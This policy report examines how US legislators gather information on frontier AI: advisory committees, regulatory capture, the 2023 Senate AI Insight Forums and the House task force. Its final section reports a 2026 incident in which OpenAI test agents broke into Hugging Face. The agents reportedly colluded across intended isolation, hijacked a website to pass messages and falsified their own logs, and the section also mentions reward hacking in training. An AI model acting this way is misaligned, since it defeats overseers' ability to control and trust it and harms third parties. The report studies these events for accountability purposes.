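# Consultation procedures for frontier AI legislation: which ones give legislators reliable information

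## What legislators need to know about frontier AI and how they can ask

A consultation procedure is the set of steps by which a legislature or government agency collects facts and opinions from outsiders before it makes a rule. Some are old and have detailed legal rules, such as the written comments US agencies have taken on draft regulations since the 1940s. Others are as informal as a senator's office sending out invitations. Legislators rely on outsiders most when a subject is technical and the people who understand it work for the companies the law would regulate, as with frontier AI.

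Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models and replace them every few months. A law tied to one model or one test score soon goes out of date, so legislators need up-to-date information even after they pass it.

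### The facts behind a bill

Suppose a legislator wants every developer to run safety tests on any model above a certain level of ability and to tell the government when something goes wrong.

To set the level, a legislator needs to know what current models can do. Developers know this best because they test models before release and have some that they have not released. University researchers and independent evaluators (organisations outside the company that test its models) can examine a public model by paying to use it like any other customer, but they need the company's permission for deeper access.

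To write the reporting clause, legislators need to know what has already gone wrong, and that knowledge is scattered. A developer has logs of what its model did. A hacked firm or a hospital knows what happened to it but may not know that others had the same problem.

Legislators also have to judge how well safeguards work, including the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, the filters around it, and the staff who watch for misuse. Outsiders can break a safeguard to prove that it fails, but only the company can measure how often it fails across millions of conversations.

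Companies know their own payrolls and testing budgets, but the cost of complying with a proposed law can only be estimated, and the estimates often come from those who would have to pay it.

Companies do not always share what they know. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to policy experts, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and firms kept quiet about what was in their training data. One expert described "stonewalling or slow-walking" of official inquiries. The experts also said that firms shared flattering examples of responsible use, which could persuade an official that no rule was necessary.

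Some scholars conclude that legislators should mostly avoid writing technology-specific laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that no legislature can gather the scattered, fast-changing information that a well-designed technology law would need, that officials therefore turn to the regulated firms for expertise, and that general law on fraud, contract and injury is usually enough. The argument is strongest against detailed rules that try to steer a technology's development. Writing a duty to report accidents takes far less foresight, though legislators still have to know what sort of accident to expect.

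### Forums, dockets and advisory committees

A closed expert forum is an invitation-only meeting between legislators and experts, without press or public. One or more legislators pick a subject, their staff draw up a guest list, the guests talk and take questions, and the organisers decide afterwards whether to publish names, written statements or a summary. No general US statute governs the guest list or requires minutes. The format is quick to arrange, and an engineer may speak more freely without reporters present, but outside experts cannot correct mistakes made in the meeting.

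A docket is the public file in which a government body collects written comments on a proposal or question. In the United States, an agency opens one with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment before the deadline. A request for information (RFI) is a list of questions, and the agency doesn't have to reply to the answers or use them. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a draft rule, and it must consider the comments and answer the significant ones in an explanation issued with the final rule. A company or advocacy group that thinks the agency ignored a serious objection can sue, which gives commenters a reason to submit real evidence and the agency a reason to read it.

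An advisory committee is a group of appointed outsiders that gives a government body collective advice. In the US executive branch, these groups work under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 after finding that committees had multiplied and that many worked out of public view. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report for Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 of these committees in the 2023 fiscal year, 58 per cent of them required by statute.

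Congress, the President or an agency head can create a committee. An agency head who does so without an order from Congress or the President must first consult the General Services Administration, which oversees the system, and explain why the agency itself, an existing committee or a public hearing could not do the work. Before it can meet, the committee must file a charter stating its purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet.

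FACA does not specify who picks committee members. Agency heads make the final choice unless a statute or presidential order gives it to someone else, and they don't have to advertise the seats. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in points of view and in the work the committee has to do. When an agency sets up a committee at its own discretion, it must also submit a written plan for achieving that balance. The act has no conflict-of-interest rules of its own, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*. Federal ethics law covers members who serve as temporary government employees, but not members whom an agency appoints to represent an industry or other interest group.

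A government employee, the designated federal officer, calls or approves each meeting, attends it, and can adjourn it. The agency announces the meeting in the *Federal Register*, with 15 days' notice according to The Fulcrum, a news site. The public may attend and file statements. The chair certifies detailed minutes, and anyone may inspect the committee's reports, drafts and working papers, subject to the exceptions in freedom-of-information law. An agency head can close part of a meeting by giving written reasons. The permitted grounds include national security and trade secrets, which cover much of what a legislator would most want to hear from an AI developer.

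A federal advisory committee lasts two years unless the President or the agency renews it or its statute sets another term. The White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) extended a list of presidential committees to 30 September 2027 in a single order. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* (2025) counted about 160 committees that the administration closed in the 2025 fiscal year, almost a third of them against the recommendation of the agencies in charge. Congress had created more than 580 of the committees, and agencies cannot close many of those on their own. But a statute does not guarantee that a committee works. Some committees stopped meeting, and the Department of Homeland Security removed every member from about a dozen.

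The act has wide exemptions. *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (Department of Commerce, 2024) leaves out the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Reserve and any committee made up entirely of federal employees. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence can exempt a committee on security grounds, and committees of the National Academy of Sciences follow separate rules. Regulations also exempt subcommittees that report only to a parent committee, and groups that an agency assembles to hear individual advice or exchange facts. An agency can therefore invite six AI companies to a private round table and stay outside FACA, as long as it asks each for its own view and not a joint recommendation.

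Courts enforce the Federal Advisory Committee Act, usually after the fact. In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers who dispute the scientific consensus on climate change to review the evidence, and kept the group's work private. According to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* (2026), two advocacy groups sued over this breach of the act and won in January 2026, well after the Energy Department had released the resulting report.

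### What reaches Congress

None of these duties applies to meetings that legislators convene for themselves, because FACA covers only groups that advise the President or the agencies. When Congress sets up a body by statute, it can apply the act to that body, exempt it, or waive a single provision such as the two-year limit.

Comments filed in dockets go to agencies, as does the advice of most advisory committees. The agency chooses the questions, reads the answers and writes the summary, so officials have already decided what mattered by the time a legislator sees the result. FACA gives Congress limited information in two ways. Committees that report to agencies file their charters with the congressional committees that oversee those agencies. When a presidential committee publishes a report, the President has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about it, or why it will do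 nothing.

Legislators also have two older ways of asking directly, hearings and letters. A congressional committee chooses the witnesses for a hearing and can subpoena them to attend. Witnesses submit written testimony and answer questions on the public record, and a false statement to Congress can be a crime. But each member has only a few minutes for questions, which a well-prepared witness can use up. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials with expertise in cybercrime, who gave a mix of useful information and points that suited the company. In a letter, legislators send a company a list of questions with a deadline. This is quick and can be very precise, but without a subpoena the company may answer in part or not at all, and outsiders cannot easily check its reply.

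### Capture, and how to tell

With both the forum and the docket, industry may shape the rules through what it tells the rule-makers. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This includes "corrosive capture", in which firms get a rule weakened or dropped.

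Carpenter and Moss also warn that people see regulatory capture far too readily. An industry may like a rule by coincidence, because an official made a mistake, or because the rule is good for both the public and business. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move. Hardly any accusation meets this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the case of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct regulator of US airline routes, probably comes closest, but even there they find the proof of intent and action incomplete.

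*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of teachers, lawyers, doctors, banks and media companies, any of whom might try to sway a regulator. A comment from a professional association therefore needs the same scrutiny as one from an AI developer.

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes information capture, which is the use of excessive information, and the burden of handling it, to gain control over a regulatory decision. It can happen without bad intent. The paper analyses it in notice-and-comment rulemaking, mainly in pollution control. The law requires an agency to consider everything it receives and sets no limit on how much anyone may send. Participants who fear a later court case put every argument on file. As the file grows more technical, groups with little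 money stop reading it and drop out, and the agency loses the critics who would have picked out the weak claims. The final rule then tends to favour the participants who could afford to stay, even if officials were determined to resist pressure.

Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, an accidental case of this would not count as regulatory capture, because nobody intended it. That hardly matters to a legislator, since the information is skewed either way. Wagner argues that the problem arises because nothing makes participants sort and condense what they send, not because the process is open. The proposed remedies include science and citizen panels to balance the most vocal participants.

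### The interviews by Wei and colleagues

There is little evidence on how AI companies in particular influence US policy, because most of that influence happens in private. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed people who observe it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four experts in the European Union and Britain. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewees saw a table of possible routes of influence and said which ones mattered most in AI policy.

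Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means shaping which questions policymakers think they face, for instance by claiming that any rule would benefit China, or by moving the debate into technical detail where the company has all the statistics. Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. The capture of academic research through money and computing power came up in ten, and information management, the withholding and selective release described above, came up in nine. The social and technical prestige of AI executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media.

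Only one interviewee mentioned information overload, the tactic closest to Wagner's concern, citing the volume of industry comments on a voluntary AI risk framework. That may be because US agencies had barely begun to write binding rules for general-purpose AI, so there were few dockets worth flooding with comments. Still, it suggests that missing facts and slanted questions are a greater risk to a legislator in the early stages of a bill than too much information.

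Most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three talked about firms using regulation against competitors.

The numbers count the interviews that treated a route as important. They don't measure how often companies use it or whether it works. Showing people a list may also prompt them to recognise what is on it. The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues looked for harmful influence, leaving aside cases in which industry's involvement helped the public. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead used news articles from around large AI events, and identified 27 known patterns of corporate capture in them. This method avoids relying on a few experts' impressions, but it can only find influence that journalists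 noticed.

### Five points for judging a consultation

Forums, dockets and committees differ so much that a comparison needs the same questions for each. Five are useful.

1. Who chose the participants? The person who controls the guest list can settle much of the outcome before anyone speaks. An open docket has no gatekeeper, but it favours people with the time and staff to write.

2. What evidence did they bring? Test results, incident logs and accounts can settle a disputed fact. An opinion from a famous executive cannot, although the interviews suggest that prestige counts for a lot with politicians.

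3. Could anyone check it? The companies hold most of the facts about frontier AI, so this is often the hardest condition to meet. A check might come from an independent evaluator with access to the model, a rival with its own data, or government staff able to repeat a test. Without one, an honest figure and a convenient one look the same to a legislator.

4. What did the organisers publish? Publication lets people who were absent find errors, and lets a later legislator see why an earlier one believed something. It may also make companies more guarded, which is the usual argument for closing the doors.

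5. How long did it take to reach something a legislator could use, such as a report, a set of recommendations or a draft clause? An accurate finding about a model's safeguards loses much of its value once the developer has replaced the model. Haste has costs too, because balancing a membership, taking comments and repeating a test all take time. Wei and colleagues, who want wider participation, concede that it can slow policy down, and call for research into ways of including more people without much delay.

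## The Senate's closed AI Insight Forums, 2023

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then Senate majority leader, said that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough to prepare AI legislation. He promised a series of closed expert forums, which he called AI Insight Forums. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators held nine forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023 and published their conclusions in May 2024.

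### How the forums worked

Schumer wanted experts to argue with one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", he said at an event that VentureBeat covered. Senate committees would then write the bills. The four hosts chose the guests and later wrote that they had aimed for a mix of AI developers, companies that use AI, hardware and software suppliers, academics, unions, think tanks and civil rights groups.

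The first forum took most of a day. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and that Schumer and Rounds then led a discussion. The other senators could not speak but could submit written questions, according to CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren criticizes upcoming closed-door AI summit between senators, tech leaders*. The hosts kept out the press and the public. Several later forums lasted only two or three hours.

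*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) notes that guests sent in written statements of up to five pages beforehand. Schumer's office later put these online. Its page for the eighth forum, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, lists 15 of the 17 speakers. The hosts never published a transcript. Most of what outsiders know about the discussions comes from guests who talked to reporters, especially Gabby Miller of the news site Tech Policy Press, who covered the whole series in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023).

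### Who was in the room

The count below uses the official guest lists in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), except for the first forum, where it uses the 22 main guests VentureBeat named.

| Forum | Companies | Trade groups | Universities | Civil society | Labour | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening forum, 13 Sept | 12 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 22 |
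| 2. Innovation, 24 Oct | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce, 1 Nov | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses, 1 Nov | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 5. Elections, 8 Nov | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability, 8 Nov | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright, 29 Nov | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| 8. Long-term risk, 6 Dec | 7 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
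| 9. National security, 6 Dec | 10 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| All nine | 64 | 10 | 20 | 48 | 16 | 7 | 165 |

Companies here include investors, consultancies and a law firm, as well as Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, the former heads of Microsoft and Google. Trade groups include professional associations. Civil society covers campaign groups, think tanks and non-profit research labs. The "others" are mostly state election officials and retired public servants.

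The official list for the first forum has 31 names, not 22. The nine extra people all came from organisations that already had someone there, which fits an Axios report that Schumer asked guests who could not stay for the afternoon to send a senior deputy. Including these nine, 169 people filled the 174 places in the series, because five came twice.

Companies and trade groups had 14 of the 22 seats (12 + 2) at the first forum, or 64 per cent, and 60 of the 143 seats (52 + 8) at the other eight, or 42 per cent. Across all nine forums they had 74 of 165 seats, or 45 per cent. Sorting people this way involves some judgment. Miller counted 44 of the first 108 guests as industry, while the table gives 46 for the same six forums.

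The civil society column also mixes groups that want opposite things. The elections forum included the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which wanted mandatory testing of AI tools, and the libertarian Cato Institute, which thought existing law covered many of the problems. At the national security forum, four of the six civil society attendees came from defence and security think tanks. Only the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice came mainly to discuss civil liberties. Miller judged that session perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

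### The session on frontier risk

Most of the forums dealt with AI already in use in hiring, lending, elections, music and weapons. Frontier models came up at the first, where Elon Musk and Schmidt raised existential risk, Mark Zuckerberg brought up open and closed models, and IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed the licences that other companies favoured. Only the eighth forum was mainly about the dangers of the most capable systems.

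The forum had 17 guests and lasted two hours, which left about seven minutes per guest if no one on the Senate side spoke. Two of the guests worked for frontier developers: Aleksander Mądry, who ran the OpenAI team that prepares for dangerous capabilities, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Miller's tracker lists only two senators besides the hosts who attended any part of the forum, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla.

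Schumer opened by giving each guest 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people at most mental tasks) would be disastrous for humanity. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, gave a double-digit percentage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because he thinks the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Several others said zero. Russell told Miller that those who said zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter, and that he was a little surprised the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

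The official summary says that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern", without saying who held which view. Some of those views are in the published statements. Bourgon's argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), by Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues the opposite and calls the claim that AI developers are "playing God" misleading. A legislator would have needed the exchange over money and belief to weigh the answers, but it reached the public only because Russell described it to a reporter.

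A probability offered in 30 seconds is also poor evidence, because nobody can check it and the guests were not all estimating the same event. In their accounts to Miller, the guests mentioned no test results or incident records from OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff could have supplied them.

### What the closed doors gained

Schumer's main argument for closing the forums was that guests would speak more candidly. After the first forum he said they had talked to each other "unvarnished". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and former White House adviser, spoke at the second forum. He told VentureBeat that people can be more direct without public talking points, but that nobody is then accountable for what they say.

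There is little sign that the executives disclosed anything new. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) found that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Zuckerberg, for instance, promoted open-source AI two months after Meta had released a free model. Russell, one of the experts, also drew part of his forum statement from written testimony he had given to an open Senate hearing in July. Guests may have made franker remarks that nobody repeated outside, but only the people in the room could have used them.

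More than 60 senators attended the first forum, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Tesla. But executives did not always need a closed meeting to speak to senators. Sam Altman of OpenAI had testified in public in May 2023, and Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that the leaders of both Microsoft and OpenAI had appeared before his subcommittee. The strongest evidence for Schumer's closed format came later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declined to testify at a public hearing on AI on 11 June 2026 but had dinner with Republican senators in private, according to a statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate has continued to hold private meetings on AI, including a briefing in September 2026.

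The format worked best when guests answered one another. The elections forum included Andy Parsons of Adobe, a software company that promotes labels for AI-made images. Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League, a civil rights group, raised news reports that Adobe had sold AI-made pictures of the Israel-Gaza conflict, and said that labelling them at the point of sale does not prevent harm once they spread. At the fourth forum, the head of the facial recognition firm Clearview AI described how Ukraine had used its software to identify Russian soldiers, and a labour leader replied that others used such tools to watch workers and unmask protesters. At the last forum, company guests asked the government to invest heavily in AI, and Matthew Biggs, president of an engineers' union, asked for strict oversight of the spending.

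Witnesses at a congressional hearing seldom have this sort of exchange, because they mostly answer members' questions. Senator John Cornyn thought the most significant thing about the first forum was that it happened at all, since the executives were competitors who did not normally sit down together. But time was always short. The fourth forum had 16 speakers in two hours, and Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, told Miller that she didn't get another turn to talk about discrimination in lending after the finance companies had described AI's benefits. Senators who were absent can't read the rebuttals, because there is no transcript.

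### Warren's objections and the later forums

Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley, who seldom agree, led the criticism. Raw Story quoted Warren as she left the first forum: "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions." Hawley boycotted it and told reporters that the biggest monopolists in the world were giving Congress tips on how to help them make money. He also wanted the executives to testify under oath. But Bernie Sanders, a frequent critic of corporations, saw no harm in a dialogue. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), Young challenged the critics to say who was missing from the guest list.

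The critics were right about the share of executives at the first forum, and less so about the rest. Unions had at least as many seats as companies at the workforce forum, and civil society outnumbered companies at the forums on elections and privacy. But the first forum, which had the most lopsided guest list, drew more senators than any other.

Senators' absence mattered more than the ban on questions. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reported that the audience at the workforce and high-impact forums, which clashed with votes on a spending package, was mostly staff. One speaker estimated that about ten senators besides the hosts came and went during the high-impact forum. Miller's tracker names 11 senators besides the hosts for the two forums on 8 November, five for 29 November, two for the forum on long-term risk and five for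 national security. Staff draft most bills, so their attendance was useful, but it meant that most senators learned about frontier AI from notes.

The objection to the forums' secrecy has held up best. Schumer told reporters in September that later forums could be open to the public, but none were. In June, after private Senate briefings on AI, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had written to him that any risks the senators identified should go on the record.

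Blumenthal's subcommittee held six open hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes them statement by statement to trace industry's influence on how senators understood the technology. Nobody can analyze the forums this way because they were closed.

### The roadmap of May 2024

The four hosts published their roadmap on 15 May 2024, eight months after the first forum and five months after the last. The 31-page document contains no draft law, and most of its recommendations begin with a phrase such as "encourages the relevant committees to consider". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the roadmap proposed few explicit guardrails.

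The most precise request is for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created and which finished its work in 2021. After the first forum, Schumer said that "one person" had asked for $32 billion (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). In his prepared closing remarks at the second forum, he said that "almost all" of the experts had called for sustained federal investment, and he cited the commission's figure himself. According to the roadmap's summary of the same forum, "all of the attendees" agreed that the government should spend at least what the commission had recommended.

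One speaker's request may have become unanimous support for a specific budget, but outsiders cannot tell without a transcript. The support was also less independent than it looks. Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, attended the first forum, and Ylli Bajraktari, its former executive director, attended the first two.

Other recommendations in the roadmap also have a visible source. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA asked at the seventh forum for a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, and the Motion Picture Association asked Congress to protect free speech if it created one. The senators ask committees to consider whether such a law is necessary, "consistent with First Amendment principles". Guests at the privacy forum largely agreed that AI legislation needed privacy rules. The senators support a comprehensive privacy law, including the limits on data collection that Chris Lewis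 of the advocacy group Public Knowledge had stressed. They also recommend faster security clearances for AI staff, which speakers on national security had wanted.

Requests for binding rules fared worse. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wanted Congress to forbid opaque models in high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate, understandable model exists. In their roadmap, the senators ask committees to explore if and when a requirement to explain decisions "may be necessary". The ACLU wanted enforceable civil liberties safeguards for national security uses of AI, but the roadmap's national security chapter is mostly about investment, staff and competition with China. The roadmap does not include a new regulatory agency, which Musk had thought likely after the first forum.

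The senators record that guests proposed several ways to decide which frontier systems to regulate, including by training computation and by purpose. The senators prefer to look at what a system can do, and to update the rules as testing improves. They ask committees to work out when the law should require testing before release, and whether companies and government need a centre for sharing information about AI risks. They also urge companies not to release systems that fail industry standards. These are sensible questions, and a rule based on capabilities should stay useful longer than one based on computation. But the senators had set out to answer such questions themselves, and five months after the last forum they passed them to committees without proposing a threshold or a test.

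In the same month, civil society groups including the AI Now Institute published a reply, a shadow report called *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). The groups argued that industry had dominated the process, and that Congress should prioritize binding rules on matters such as privacy, discrimination and corporate power over subsidies. AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, had estimated the combined wealth of the first forum's guests at $550 billion and doubted that such a group could represent the public. The groups had a fair case that binding rules were missing. The guest lists support their claim of industry dominance more for the first forum than for the whole series, although industry did get the roadmap's firmest commitment.

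Very little of the roadmap became law. Schumer had spoken of legislation within months, and in December Rounds told Axios that the hosts were considering "five or six" bills, which he would not name (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). When the roadmap came out, the law firm Mintz thought comprehensive AI legislation unlikely in that Congress (*Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda*, 2024). The Congress ended in January 2025 without such a law and without the $32 billion. The best-known later statute on a subject the roadmap covered is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The roadmap had supported considering a law of that kind, but the bill came from Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar after a campaign by victims and their families, and it does not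 concern frontier models.

### The House task force

The House of Representatives used a task force instead. In February 2024 its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, chaired the task force with Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had studied computer science. The members came from about 20 committees, so people who would later handle AI bills took part in the inquiry. They consulted more than 100 experts over several months in hearings and round tables.

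Their report came out on 17 December 2024, ten months after the appointment, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It is much more detailed than the Senate roadmap and more cautious about new law. The members recommended that existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, that Congress proceed in small steps, and that it first ask whether a problem is new or an old one that AI has made worse. A committee could turn these recommendations into a bill more easily than the Senate's list of subjects to consider. But the Congress and the task force both ended about two weeks after the report appeared.

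The task force had said that whether federal law should override state AI laws was a complicated question, and it had recommended a study of existing rules. This advice did not bind the next House, which in May 2025 passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

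## Congress and the Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where software developers store and share code. Members of Congress now had a specific event to ask about, whereas senators at the 2023 forums had mostly gathered opinions. California already required large developers to report serious incidents to the state, but no federal law required OpenAI to tell Congress anything. Over the next eleven weeks, members got their information from the two companies, three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices, and outsiders who found the agents' messages on the open web.

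### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Representative Casar (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI realised its models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

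Hugging Face gave legislators the only account of the breach that did not depend on OpenAI. Its staff could see what had reached their servers, but not what had happened inside OpenAI beforehand.

OpenAI released information about the incident in stages: an update on 28 July, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August, and a technical report on 26 August. At Black Hat, its staff said that the activity leading up to the breach had begun in May, two months earlier than anyone outside the company had known, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that models in some training runs had received rewards after using methods their developers never intended, which may have reinforced the behaviour behind the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before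 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's admission about training was probably its most useful disclosure for someone drafting a bill, because it suggests that a duty to report incidents should cover models in training as well as released products. But only OpenAI had the training records, and no outsider confirmed what the company said about them.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests frontier models. OpenAI invited it to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the study with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

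The researchers first spent two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August, after they asked how it had put together the data. It invited them for two more days in mid-August, after they complained in a second private report that the data were incomplete, and on that visit they got a fuller set. The researchers got more data by persisting, but OpenAI decided each time whether to let them return.

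By the end, the three people doing the analysis had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They could not read all of this in the time available, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable.

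Some of the agents had also tried to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, so investigators of AI incidents cannot assume that the logs are accurate.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven of those 18 days. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. The two reports appeared together, but METR did not see OpenAI's before publication or try to confirm it, so METR's report was not an audit of OpenAI's.

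METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models. It could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. One of these cuts concerned the agents' reasoning. METR had privately given OpenAI more than 100 extracts, and OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let it quote only thirty. METR paraphrased some of the others.

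In a footnote, the investigators say they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Any voluntary arrangement has this weakness, because evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

Legislators still learned far more from these six days than from anything else in the affair. They found out that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. But other researchers could not repeat the analysis because OpenAI did not release the transcripts.

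### The letters

Members of Congress from both parties wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

| Date (2026) | Sender | Request | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | The logs, and answers to 23 questions | 24 August |
| 2 September | Casar | Full answers to the August letter, and future findings | 15 September |
| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Answers to 7 questions | 24 September |
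| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley, Republican | Documents, and answers to 16 questions | 1 October |
| 10 September | Senator Chris Van Hollen, Democrat | Access to information for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately |

OpenAI answered the first letter on 31 August, a week late. It referred the members to its conference talk, its blog post, METR's report and reports by other companies. Casar (2026) replied that this was insufficient and listed the missing information: how often models had reached the internet without permission, the explanation for reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety policy, and whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency.

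The published reports helped Casar's office ask better questions. In August, his office could only ask in general terms when OpenAI had learned of the problem. With the reports, he could point out that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company had let the tests continue both times.

On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May and used it as a message board. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Reuters as saying that OpenAI officials had learned of this "weeks ago but kept it under wraps". The researchers who found the site counted nearly 20,000 posts and thought OpenAI had known by June (Blumenthal, 2026). On either account, OpenAI probably knew about the website when it replied to the House members, who had asked about other incidents of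 this kind in their letter of 10 August. In a footnote to the reply, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them.

The website was also the easiest part of the story to check, because the posts were public. The evidence for a wider pattern was weaker at first. Blumenthal told Altman that there were signs of more hijacked sites, citing in a footnote a thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that six research groups said that week that agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites. METR could not have settled whether they had, because its investigation went back only to 26 June.

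Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators, citing a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. The one-week figure fits the transcripts METR received better than it fits the 18 days formally in scope. METR called OpenAI "very forthcoming" and thanked it for sharing additional data, but that doesn't rule out OpenAI having decided which records METR could see.

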